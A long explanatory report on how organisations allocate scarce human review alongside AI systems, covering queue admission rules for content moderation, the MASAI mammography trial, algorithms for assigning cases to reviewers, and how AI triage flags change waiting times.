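Suppose one insult arrives every hour and the only reviewer can review only one every two hours. Even under the benchmark, half the insults go unreviewed. At 100 points per unreviewed insult, the benchmark's loss is 50 points an hour. With no human review, the loss is 100 points an hour, so the regret is 50 points an hour.

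If the platform instead sends every insult to the reviewer, the queue grows by about one post every two hours. Eventually each post waits so long that nobody is viewing it by the time the reviewer reaches it. Lykouris and Weng prove that once the system has run for 21 post lifetimes, this policy loses at least two thirds as much as having no reviewer, so at least 67 points an hour here. Over time, the loss approaches 100 points an hour.

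Under BACID, the queue in this example would stop growing at eight posts. Their delay would add at most 8 × 0.5 = 4 points an hour to the loss, bringing the total to about 54.

The general results concern how regret grows as posts attract views for longer. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to ℓ_max both with no human review and with review of everything. A fixed threshold can do as badly as no review, because all the arriving posts may be of a kind that it excludes. BACID's regret is at most a constant times

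w√(Kℓ_max) + K,

where w is the number of periods within which the benchmark can shift reviewers' time to meet demand. If lifetimes become four times as long, the first term only doubles. No fixed rule based on queue length can improve on this square-root growth in general.

The reason is a trade-off between refusing posts and making them wait. In the example Lykouris and Weng use for the proof, posts arrive as fast as one reviewer can handle them, each unreviewed post loses one point per period, and the policy stops admitting posts when Θ are waiting. As long as Θ is below the lifetime ℓ, the average loss is at least

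ℓ/(4Θ + 2) + Θ(Θ − 1)/(4Θ + 2).

The first term is the loss from posts the policy turns away, and the second is the loss from waiting. With a lifetime of 400 periods, a limit of 5 gives a loss of at least 19.1 because the policy turns away too many posts. A limit of 100 gives a loss of at least 25.6 because posts wait too long. A limit of 20, the square root of 400, gives a loss of 9.5.

These bounds do not show how much a particular platform would gain, which also depends on the constants and on how evenly work arrives, so Lykouris and Weng ran a simulation of 500,000 periods with two kinds of post. An average of 0.6 posts arrived per period. Reviewers could handle 0.45 posts per period, except during regular shortages, a fifth of the time, when they could handle only 0.1. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods. The other policies did much worse, including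 one that adjusted its admissions to the known arrival and staffing rates but ignored the actual queue. The simulation used the same simplified model as the proofs, so it does not test how well that model describes a real platform.

### Reserving some reviews for learning

BACID uses an estimate of how harmful each kind of post is on average. When a platform has to learn this from its reviews, a common approach is optimism, which means assuming that an unfamiliar kind of post would do as much harm without review as the evidence plausibly allows. The software is then more likely to send such posts to reviewers, and each review narrows the estimate.

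Lykouris and Weng show that optimism can fail when posts have to queue. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but people view videos for a much shorter time. The software therefore keeps a longer queue of texts. Reviewers always work on the longer queue, so they never reach a video. Without verdicts on videos, the software keeps estimating their average harm at zero and leaves them all online.

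A learning version called OLBACID adds a queue to collect reviews of posts when it is still unclear whether posts of their kind do more harm or good on average. The queue holds only one post at a time, but reviewers must take that post before any other. Once the average is clear enough, the software stops using the queue for that kind of post.

In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the optimistic version reviewed no videos, while OLBACID soon learned that most were harmful. OLBACID's regret bound includes an extra term for learning, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of periods. An organisation could instead set aside a fixed share of reviewers to label posts, but Lykouris and Weng argue that this wastes time because the need for labels changes.

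A real platform has far more than two kinds of post. With thousands of separate queues, each would be short even when reviewers were overloaded, and BACID would send too many posts to review. A further version, COLBACID, groups kinds of post that take about the same time to review and measures the length of each group's queue. It also uses features the posts share, so a verdict on one kind improves the estimates for others. Sharing verdicts this way works if expected harm is a weighted sum of those features.

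All three versions assume that the share of harmful posts within each kind never changes. If scammers started to imitate a kind of post that OLBACID had learned was safe, it could be slow to detect the change.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers always discover the truth, and leave imperfect reviewers as an open problem. The assumption matters because a mistaken reviewer can replace a correct automatic decision with a wrong one.

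Suppose reviewers miss 10% of harmful posts and wrongly remove 10% of harmless ones. The table adds a third invented kind of post, holiday photos. Of these, 1% are harmful, with a harm of 10 an hour each, and 99% are harmless, with a benefit of 1 each.

| Kind of post | Hourly loss without review | Hourly loss after review | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Health advice | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
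| Holiday photos | 0.1 | 0.109 | −0.009 |

Reviewing insults and health advice is still worthwhile, although it achieves less than BACID assumes. Reviewing holiday photos does slightly more harm than good, even when reviewers have time to spare. Reviewers catch most of the few harmful photos, but they also remove 10% of the far more numerous harmless ones. BACID would still admit a photo for review whenever the queue of photos was short, because its formula treats every review as an improvement.

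The mistakes would also distort the learning version's estimates. Reviewers would label 10.8% of the photos harmful, although only 1% are. If the software treated those labels as correct, it would estimate that the average photo does a net harm of 0.19 an hour, when it actually has a net benefit of 0.89. It would then start removing holiday photos automatically.

A platform could reduce the first problem by replacing r in the admission rule with the measured gain from a real review, but it would need to know how often reviewers err on each kind of post. Makhijani and colleagues describe CLARA, a statistical tool Facebook had for estimating this in 2021. It estimated each reviewer's error rates from reviewers' decisions and combined several verdicts on the same post. Several verdicts improve accuracy but take more review time, so the platform also has to decide which cases deserve a second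 reviewer.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

Breast screening programmes in Sweden normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms needed only one reader. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two readers between April 2021 and December 2022, and the analysis excluded 19 of them.

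The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University, where the trial was based. No woman received a result from software alone, whereas software alone decides what happens to posts that fall outside a platform's two thresholds.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. That works out at 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, reports a measured reduction in screen-reading workload of 44.2%.

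Radiologists found more cancers with AI support, despite doing fewer readings. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an early analysis of 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). The share of healthy women called back for more tests did not rise significantly.

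Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused illness. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and which were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

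The medical news site ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction in later cancer diagnoses, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, but it did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. With AI support, there were fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer with a tumour larger than two centimetres or growth into the skin or chest wall (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these only as descriptive figures.

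Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with the usual two readers, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Even two specialists reading every image missed about a quarter of the cancers found by the end of follow-up, whereas BACID assumes that human review is perfect.

Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, 1.4 more than in the other group, while interval cancers were only 0.2 per 1,000 lower. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. The next screening round might have caught some of the extra cancers, and others might never have caused harm, but the follow-up so far cannot show how many.

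The trial also does not show how much of the gain came from the way it allocated readers, because the radiologists also had the software's marks and no group had one form of help without the other. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also covers AI-STREAM, a Korean study that tested AI support in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 with no change in the number of readers. The marks may therefore explain much of the extra detection in Sweden, while the allocation of readers explains most of the saved work. A programme that copied the allocation but left out the marks might not get the same results.

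In MASAI, the mammograms with the highest scores got a second reader, whereas a two-threshold rule sends the middle scores to people. MASAI's approach makes sense when cancer is rare and no decision is automatic. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the software version used in MASAI gave the top score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If the same was true in Sweden, only about 6 in 100 women with a score of 10 had a cancer that screening detected. The highest-scoring cases were therefore also the most uncertain, and the ones where a second opinion was most likely to help.

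A fixed cut-off is also easier to manage in screening than on a platform, because clinics schedule their appointments. But the same cut-off can select different cases after a software update. The same comparison found that a newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with either version, so more than half of them would have gone to a single reader under the MASAI rule. After an update, a programme would need to recheck how many women score 10, and how many cancers score lower, before relying on the old cut-off.

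## Who should review which case, and who should decide that?

After an organisation decides which cases people will review, it still has to assign each case to a reviewer. Reviewers make different mistakes, so the outcome can depend on who reviews the case. Under BACID's assumption that reviewers never make mistakes, the choice of reviewer would affect only how long a case takes.

Reviewers can pick cases from a shared list, a supervisor can hand them out, each reviewer can take the next case in rotation, or an algorithm can assign cases.

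| Method | Information behind the choice | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | What reviewers know about their own skills and how hard each case looks | Reviewers leave slow or badly paid cases to others |
| Supervisor's choice | Knowledge of the staff, including facts that no database records | It takes time, and the supervisor may lean on a trusted few |
| Rotation | Whose turn it is | Cases go to people who are bad at that kind of case |
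| Algorithm | Records of past decisions and current workloads | The records may be sparse or out of date |

### When reviewers pick their own cases

A shared list lets whoever is free take the most pressing case. Intelerad, which sells radiology software, argues in its *Workflow Best Practices Guide* that assigning every scan in advance slows a practice down, because an important scan can wait for a radiologist who is stuck on a difficult one. If managers respond by moving overdue scans to someone else, radiologists soon learn that they can get rid of a scan by ignoring it.

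But a shared list also lets people avoid unattractive work. Lagzi, Quiroga and colleagues (2023), in *Negative externality on service level across priority classes*, studied a platform where radiologists working from home choose scans from a common pool. According to WVU Today's *As patients wait for imaging results, WVU research links delays* (2023), the data covered more than 2.1 million imaging studies of 251 types, from 62 hospitals, read by 115 radiologists. Such radiologists often earn a set amount per study, however long it takes, so studies that pay more for the time they take are more attractive.

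The hospitals gave each study one of four priorities. "Hyperacute" meant that a patient's life was in danger, and "stat", which covered almost two thirds of the studies, meant a serious but not life-threatening condition. "Expedited" studies were no more medically urgent than "routine" ones, but something else depended on them, such as a bed that another patient needed.

Lagzi and colleagues found that lower-priority studies were completed sooner if they paid better for the work involved, and that high-priority studies took longer if they needed more work. The choices also affected other patients, because higher-priority studies took longer and were more likely to miss their deadlines when the pool held many attractive low-priority ones.

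The most urgent patients do not seem to have suffered. Quiroga told WVU Today that radiologists neglected studies of middling priority, and the expedited group had the highest share of delays. He thinks the underlying cause is a payment scale that doesn't match the work each type of study takes. Because correcting the scale would be expensive, he suggests that the platform hide some attractive routine studies whenever expedited ones are about to miss their deadlines. He expects that this would cost almost nothing and that radiologists would not notice it, although they would lose access to some of their best-paid work.

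Letting doctors choose which case to review next can waste time even when each doctor has a separate queue. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and Staats (2018) analysed 2.4 million radiological diagnoses from a setting where cases were assigned to doctors' queues at random but doctors could change the order. Doctors moved forward the cases they expected to finish quickly and grouped similar ones together, and they did so more as they gained experience. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could estimate how reordering affected productivity. They found that reordering lowered productivity and that putting the shortest cases first was especially harmful.

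Doctors worked faster when similar cases happened to arrive together, but when they grouped cases themselves, the grouping took more time than the repetition saved. Health Imaging's *Rads who march their own worklist beat* quotes the researchers' estimate that leaving the order alone could have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised annual profits by 3%. The result suggests that software should do the grouping, since it could keep the benefit without using the doctors' time.

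Case picking also distorts comparisons between staff. In Health Imaging's *How to prevent cherry picking on radiology worklists*, radiology executive Bergey points out that it makes the picker look more productive than they are and everyone else less so. She prefers to measure workload by the time and complexity of each case.

### Assigning cases by relative strength

Rotation prevents picking, but it takes no account of skill. An organisation that knows how likely each reviewer is to decide each case correctly can do better by treating assignment as an optimisation problem. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that reviewer j decides case i correctly, and let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if she gets the case and 0 if she does not. The task is to

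maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼAᵢⱼ,

which is the expected number of correct decisions. Each case must go to exactly one reviewer, and no reviewer may get more cases than she has time for.

Suppose that two of the invented organisation's reviewers, Ana and Ben, have time for two cases each.

| Case | Ana's chance of being right | Ben's chance of being right | Ana's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious scam | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
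| Regional slang | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Insult | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Coded threat | 75% | 55% | 20 points |

Ana is better than Ben at all four cases. If she could take them all, she would get 3.48 right on average, but she has time for only two. The best plan gives her the slang and the threat, where her advantage is largest, and gives Ben the scam and the insult. Together they get 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.95 + 0.80 = 3.40 right on average.

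Some sensible-looking rules do worse. If Ana takes the two cases she is most likely to get right, the scam and the slang, the total falls to 3.23. Another rule is to send each case, as it arrives, to the best reviewer who still has time. If the scam and the insult arrive first, Ana spends her time on cases Ben could have handled nearly as well, and the total is 2.98, lower than the average of 3.19 from splitting the cases at random.

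Optimisation can help only if reviewers' relative strengths vary from case to case. If Ana were 10 points better than Ben at everything, every split would produce the same total. As with V(x), the objective can give extra weight to the most serious mistakes.

### Estimating each reviewer's mistakes

In practice nobody knows these percentages, so an organisation has to estimate them from past decisions. Leading methods for assigning cases across a team assumed that every reviewer had given an opinion on every past case, but most organisations pay for only one opinion per case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called DeCCaF that can learn from records with only one opinion per case. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

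DeCCaF has three parts. One is a classifier that estimates the probability of fraud and can decide some cases itself. Another is a model of the reviewers' mistakes, trained on past cases that each record the one person who reviewed the case and whether that person was right. For a new case, the model estimates how likely each reviewer is to decide correctly.

Alves and colleagues train one model for the whole team because each reviewer's own record may be too short to learn from. If most reviewers struggle with a certain kind of application, the model can learn this from their combined records. It can also learn how reviewers differ, because the reviewer's identity is one of its inputs.

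The third part is a solver, a program that searches for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions. It works on one batch of cases at a time, such as a day's flags, and keeps within a separate limit for each reviewer. Only the solver uses these limits, so the organisation does not have to retrain anything when someone is ill. The solver, Google's CP-SAT, usually finds a good assignment quickly but can take a very long time to prove that no better one exists. Alves and colleagues found no significant improvement from letting it run for more than a minute.

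Both models give more serious mistakes more weight in training. In the main version of the test, wrongly rejecting an honest customer counted 0.057 times as much as accepting a fraudster, so one missed fraud was as bad as about 17 or 18 wrongful rejections.

### DeCCaF's results on simulated fraud reviewers

The test used a public set of one million artificial bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. One classifier flagged suspicious applications. DeCCaF then divided these about equally among nine reviewers and a second classifier. Alves and colleagues simulated the reviewers too, giving each one a formula that made errors more or less likely depending on the application and the first classifier's score. DeCCaF learned from about 2,900 past decisions per reviewer, on cases assigned at random.

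The table shows the average penalty for mistakes per 100 flagged applications, where one missed fraud counts as 1. The first classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of honest applications in one version and about 15% in the other.

| Policy | 5% wrongly flagged | 15% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Second classifier decides everything | 4.58 | 4.01 |
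| Assign at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Send each case to the best reviewer with time left | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

In the version with more flags, sending each case to the best available reviewer was no better than random assignment, much as in the example of Ana and Ben. That policy also modelled each reviewer separately, so the comparison does not show how much of DeCCaF's advantage came from the solver and how much from modelling the team jointly.

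Alves and colleagues also divided and multiplied the cost of a wrongful rejection by five, which gave six scenarios in all. They report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. DeCCaF was significantly better than every alternative in five scenarios. In the sixth, which had fewer flags and the lowest cost for wrongful rejections, it beat random assignment in only 56% of trials, which could be due to chance. At that cost, the model of the reviewers was worse than chance at predicting which of their decisions would be right. DeCCaF still outperformed the alternatives when there were more flags, perhaps because it could identify which cases to give to the second classifier.

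The simulated reviewers were easier to model than real ones would be. Their mistakes depended only on information the software also had, and they never got tired or hurried. Random assignment of past cases also helped. If reviewers had picked their own cases, those who avoided difficult applications would have left almost no record of how well they handled them.

### Learning while cases arrive

DeCCaF learns from a fixed set of past decisions and assigns a whole batch of cases at once. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) covers cases that arrive one at a time, with estimates that improve after every decision. The agents can be people or AI models, and each has a target share of the work.

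They prove that the best policy puts a price on each agent's capacity. If μₐ(x) is the probability that agent a is right about a case with features x, and λₐ is that agent's price, the case should go to whoever has the highest value of

μₐ(x) − λₐ.

With a price of 0.10 for Ana and zero for Ben, the scam is worth 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88 with Ana and 0.95 with Ben, so Ben gets it. The same calculation gives Ben the insult and Ana the other two cases, which is the best plan found earlier. Any price for Ana between 0.05 and 0.20 gives the same plan. The previous section put a single price on all reviewers' time, but here each reviewer has a separate price.

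The agent that is best on average isn't necessarily best for every case. In one illustration, the language model LLaMa-13B got 47% of a set of multiple-choice questions right, and another model, Cohere Small, got 32% right. But Cohere Small did better on college chemistry, so it made sense to send it those questions.

When each of two agents is better at some cases and there is enough capacity to use both where they are better, the gain over random assignment is

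(1 − α)p₁d₁ + αp₂d₂.

Here α is the first agent's share of the work, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of cases at which each agent is better, and d₁ and d₂ are their average advantages on those cases. Suppose two reviewers split the work equally, and each is better at half the cases, one by 20 percentage points and the other by 10. Assigning each case to the reviewer who is better at it then raises accuracy by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

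The right penalty for each agent is unknown at first, so Wu and colleagues estimate it with a running balance, Q. The balance rises by 1 − α when the agent gets a case and falls by α when it does not, but never goes below zero. Each case goes to the agent with the highest estimated accuracy minus η × Q, where η sets how strictly the system enforces the targets.

Suppose Ana and Ben should each get half the cases, η is 0.2 and the cases arrive in the order of the table.

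- Ana gets the scam, and her balance rises to 0.5.
- Ana's score for the slang is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and Ben's is 0.60, so Ana gets it and her balance rises to 1.
- Ana's score for the insult is 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65 and Ben's is 0.80, so Ben gets it. Both balances are now 0.5.
- Ana's score for the threat is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 and Ben's is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, so Ana gets it.

Ana has received three of the four cases, although her target was half. The method meets its targets only over the long run, so it would not suit a reviewer who has time for exactly two cases. A larger η keeps workloads closer to the targets but weakens the guarantee on accuracy. DeCCaF's limits, by contrast, apply to every batch.

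Wu and colleagues tested the method on tables, images and text, using human annotators, classifiers and language models, and reported systematic gains over random assignment in the same proportions. The main version assumes the truth becomes known right after each decision. They say it can be adapted for delays, but a child protection agency that waits two years for an outcome would learn very slowly.

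### Giving the hard cases to the same people

If Ana and Ben each received a random mix of cases, Ana would be right 87% of the time and Ben 72.5%. The best plan gives Ana the two hardest cases, so she is right 82.5% of the time and Ben 87.5%. A manager who compared their accuracy under this plan would wrongly conclude that Ben was the better reviewer.

Alves and colleagues warn about this effect because organisations routinely evaluate fraud analysts on their performance. They suggest periodically giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those. The results would also show whether any reviewer's strengths had changed, and so provide new training data.

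Assigning a few cases at random would reduce accuracy only slightly. If the invented organisation's 120 daily reviews had the same mix as the example, the best plan would produce 102 correct decisions a day and random assignment about 96. Assigning 12 of the 120 at random, and the rest by the best plan, would lose about 0.6 correct decisions a day.

Random cases correct the measurement, but Ana would still get most of the difficult work. If the organisation paid by the case, she would also earn less than Ben because her cases take longer. Ben would get little practice with slang, so the organisation would struggle to review those cases if Ana left. It could limit each reviewer's total minutes instead of the number of cases, or cap the number of hard cases per person. Either rule can lower expected accuracy today, but Heydari's model of skills suggests that giving Ben practice could recover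 some of that loss later.

### Dividing the assignment between a person and an algorithm

A supervisor may know that Ana has just spent an hour on distressing material, that Ben is related to someone in a case, or that two cases concern the same household. An optimiser lacks this information unless somebody records it. But a busy supervisor may have only seconds to assign each case.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to divide assignment decisions between an algorithm and a person who has better information but little time. The system, CoMatch, makes the assignments it is most confident about and leaves the rest to the person. In the experiment, people assigned patients to appointments. This is mathematically the same kind of problem as assigning cases to reviewers, because in both, places are limited and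 some pairings are more likely to succeed than others.

Each task had 20 patients and ten half-day slots with two places each. The aim was to maximise the number of patients likely to attend. CoMatch first placed some patients, choosing the set of pairings with the highest total confidence. A participant then had two minutes to place the others, using a grid in which darker green meant a higher chance of attending. The grid did not show the patients CoMatch had already placed.

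Participants had better information than the algorithm by design. The algorithm used only a patient's general type, while the grid also reflected a personal detail. For some types and slots, the algorithm estimated a 40% chance of attendance for everyone, but participants could distinguish the many patients who were almost certain to come from the many who were almost certain not to.

The researchers recruited 856 people online and excluded 56 who failed attention checks. The remaining 800 each completed eight tasks, with 5 to 20 patients left to place in each. They received £2, and the best 4% received another £8. Pilot participants often failed to finish in 90 seconds, so the researchers extended the limit to two minutes.

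Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues then used the recorded answers to simulate a system that tried different divisions of the work and gradually settled on the best one. Expected attendance rose as people placed more of the patients, up to 18 of the 20, and then fell. It was higher when people placed 18 and the algorithm placed only the remaining two than when either placed everyone.

The best division varied with ability.

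| Participants, ranked by performance | Patients the person should place |
|---|---|
| Best 40% | 20 of 20 |
| Middle 20% | 15 of 20 |
| Worst 40% | 18 of 20, though no division was reliably better |

The best participants did not need the algorithm. The result for the worst participants partly reflects how the researchers handled unfinished tasks. If time ran out, the researchers put the remaining patients into free places at random. When they left those patients without appointments, the best number for this group fell from 18 to 10.

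Time pressure seems to explain much of the benefit of dividing the work between people and the algorithm. Participants left more patients unplaced as their share of the work grew, and those who finished every task came close to the best possible result even when they had to place all 20 patients. The benefit might have disappeared if participants had been given more time. The best share to give the algorithm would probably have been larger if participants had had worse information.

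CoMatch also chooses only how many decisions to pass on, and keeps the ones it is most confident about. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that the number of patients is a poor measure of difficulty, because even a short list can be hard if the options look alike. A better system might give a supervisor the assignments where her extra knowledge matters most.

Neither DeCCaF nor CoMatch tested supervisors who knew their staff, so the value of knowing them is still uncertain. An organisation can put some of that knowledge into the solver. If Ben is away, his limit becomes zero, and if he is related to someone in a case, the solver can rule out that pairing. The supervisor then has more time to look for problems that nobody has recorded.

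## Do flagged cases get seen sooner, and who waits longer?

Moving flagged cases to the front of a queue usually gets them seen sooner, but it doesn't give reviewers any more time. Suppose three cases are waiting for one reviewer, who needs ten minutes for each. They wait 0, 10 and 20 minutes. If a flag moves the last case to the front, that case waits 0 minutes and the other two each wait 10 minutes longer, so the total wait is still 30 minutes.

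### How much waiting a flag moves

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average waits when cases arrive at random. Consider one reader who must see every case and always finishes the case in hand before starting another. Flagged cases go ahead of the rest, and within each group the oldest case goes first. The average waits are

flagged cases: W₀ / (1 − ρ₁)

other cases: W₀ / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)).

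Here ρ is the reader's utilisation, and ρ₁ is the part that comes from flagged cases. W₀ is the average time a new arrival waits for the reader to finish the current case, counting zero if the reader is free. It equals ½(λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the arrival rates of flagged and other cases, and s₁ and s₂ are the averages of their squared reading times. The squares give extra weight to long readings, because a new case is more likely to arrive during a long reading than during a short one.

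Suppose utilisation is 90% and reading times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes. A reading in progress then has another 10 minutes to run on average, however long it has already taken. The reader is busy 90% of the time, so W₀ = 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes. If the classifier flags 13.5% of cases, as in the running example, ρ₁ = 0.135 × 0.9 = 0.1215.

In first-come order, cases wait an average of W₀/(1 − ρ) = 9/0.1 = 90 minutes. If flagged cases go first, they wait an average of 9/0.8785, or about 10 minutes, and the rest wait about 102 minutes.

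Each unflagged case waits only 12 minutes longer because the delay is spread over so many cases. But the unflagged cases include the fifth of urgent cases that the classifier missed, so these also wait longer than they would without it. At 80% sensitivity, the average urgent case waits 0.8 × 10.2 + 0.2 × 102.4, or about 29 minutes. That is 61 minutes less than before, while the average non-urgent case waits 3 minutes more.

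Of every 135 cases moved ahead in the queue, 95 are false alarms. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) analyses how to order cases when only the predicted type of each case is known but the harm from delay depends on its true type. If a minute's delay does 10 units of harm for an urgent case and 1 for any other, the average harm is 3.7 per flagged case and 1.1 per unflagged case. Flagged cases should still go first unless they take more than about 3.3 times as long to read, because a long case delays everyone behind it.

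Priority achieves much more when the reader is busy. The table repeats the calculation at other levels of utilisation, with average waits in minutes.

| Utilisation | First-come order | Flagged | Not flagged | Average urgent case with priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 80% | 40 | 9 | 45 | 16 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 102 | 29 |
| 95% | 190 | 11 | 218 | 52 |

At 50% utilisation, flags save the average urgent case less than four minutes. At 90%, they save an hour, but a modest amount of extra help would do the same. If a colleague took one case in nine, utilisation would fall to 80% and the average wait across all cases to 40 minutes, without any flags.

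Lowering the threshold catches more urgent cases, but those it still misses wait longer. If the classifier flagged half of all cases and caught 95% of the urgent ones, flagged cases would wait 16 minutes at 90% utilisation and the rest 164. The average urgent case would wait 24 minutes instead of 29, but one in 20 would wait nearly three hours. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting delays for missed X-rays as dangerously long. A hospital can limit these delays by moving any scan to the front after a maximum wait, although flagged scans would then lose some of the time they had gained.

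### Several programs sharing one queue

A hospital may run several programs that each look for a different condition. The FDA has cleared more than 87 products that flag scans for faster reading, most of which look for only one condition. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) presents multi-QuCAD, free software from FDA researchers that estimates how each program changes the wait for the other programs' patients and for patients with conditions that no program looks for.

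In one of their examples, a single radiologist reads brain scans. One program detects a blocked large artery, and another detects a subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding between the brain and its outer covering. No program detects a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that also needs urgent treatment. The programs' sensitivities and specificities, between 91% and 94%, are averages for products that the FDA has cleared. If the radiologist is busy 80% of the time and takes 30 minutes per scan on average, the two-class formulas give the following waits.

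| Condition | Does a program look for it? | First-come order | With both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked large artery | Yes | 120 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Subdural haemorrhage | Yes | 120 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | No | 120 minutes | 139 minutes |

A hospital that measured waiting times for only the first two conditions would find large reductions and miss the delay to the third. That delay would be even longer if the subdural program made no mistakes, because the program wrongly flags about 7% of the subarachnoid scans and the radiologist therefore reads them sooner.

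Too many false alarms can also reduce the time a program saves for patients with the condition it is meant to find. When Mastrianni and colleagues simulated the artery program alone, the time it saved patients with blocked arteries peaked when it wrongly flagged about 20% of the blockage-free scans it checked. At that rate, patients with subdural bleeding waited less than 15 minutes longer than in first-come order. As false alarms increased further, the time saved shrank and the delay for subdural patients grew to about 50 minutes.

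Multi-QuCAD can also rank the flags, so that a suspected blocked artery goes ahead of a suspected bleed. The average wait for group k is then

W₀ / ((1 − σₖ₋₁)(1 − σₖ)),

where σₖ is the share of the reader's time taken up by group k and all the groups ahead of it, and σ₀ is zero. In the earlier example with 10-minute readings, suppose the hospital splits the flagged 13.5% into a top group of 5% and a second group of 8.5%. Their average waits are 9.4 and 10.7 minutes, compared with 10.2 for both if they share one group. Ranking makes little difference here because few cases are flagged.

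Prioritisation can affect waits much more when software puts many patients in the higher urgency groups. In a simulated outpatient department, *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) found that AI prioritisation cut critical patients' average wait from 36.1 minutes in first-come order to 7.5 minutes. But patients in the next group, "high" urgency, waited 52.2 minutes instead of 31.8, probably because the software had moved about 111 of 161 apparently low-urgency patients into higher groups.

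Mastrianni and colleagues' formulas mostly agreed with their simulations to within 10%, but researchers have checked only an earlier version, with one program and one disease, against real hospital data. The data for a full test are difficult to collect because they would have to include the true condition and waiting time of every patient on the list.

### When flags exceed review capacity

The formulas work only when utilisation is below 100%. The invented organisation is above that level, with 135 flags a day and time for only 120 reviews, so its backlog reaches 300 cases after 20 days. If reviewers work in order of arrival, a new flag at that point waits two and a half days. Roughly 89 of the 300 waiting cases are harmful, given the classifier's precision of about 30%.

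Reviewing the highest-scoring cases first would keep their wait short, but an average of 15 lower-scoring cases a day would still go unreviewed. The organisation has to add reviewers, use an admission rule to turn some cases away, or accept a growing backlog.

If the organisation matched capacity to demand only after the backlog had formed, doing 135 reviews a day, it would keep up with new flags on average but still have the 300 old ones. At 150 a day, it would need another 20 days to clear them. Reviewers could also catch up by spending less time on each case, but they might make more mistakes.

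### Waiting times after hospitals added flags

A flag can change waits only if it changes the order in which people work. O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with software that checks head scans for bleeding. Their hospital in Texas introduced it in three steps between 2017 and 2019: first a pop-up notice on a side monitor, then a mark on suspicious scans in the reading list, and finally reordering of the list based on those marks. Waiting times changed only when the list was reordered.

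Stempniak, in *Artificial intelligence prioritizes radiologists’ CT work list, reducing turnaround and wait times*, reported that reordering cut the wait from about 15.75 minutes to 12.01. But O'Neill and colleagues' abstract compares flagged and unflagged scans, both with reordering in place. Flagged scans waited 12.02 minutes and unflagged scans waited 15.45. Some of that gap could come from reordering making unflagged scans wait longer, so it does not show how much time flagged patients saved.

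A later study of head scans also found no benefit from a pop-up. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, Savage and colleagues compared 9,954 scans from before and after one hospital installed the software in 2021, and found that neither accuracy nor turnaround improved.

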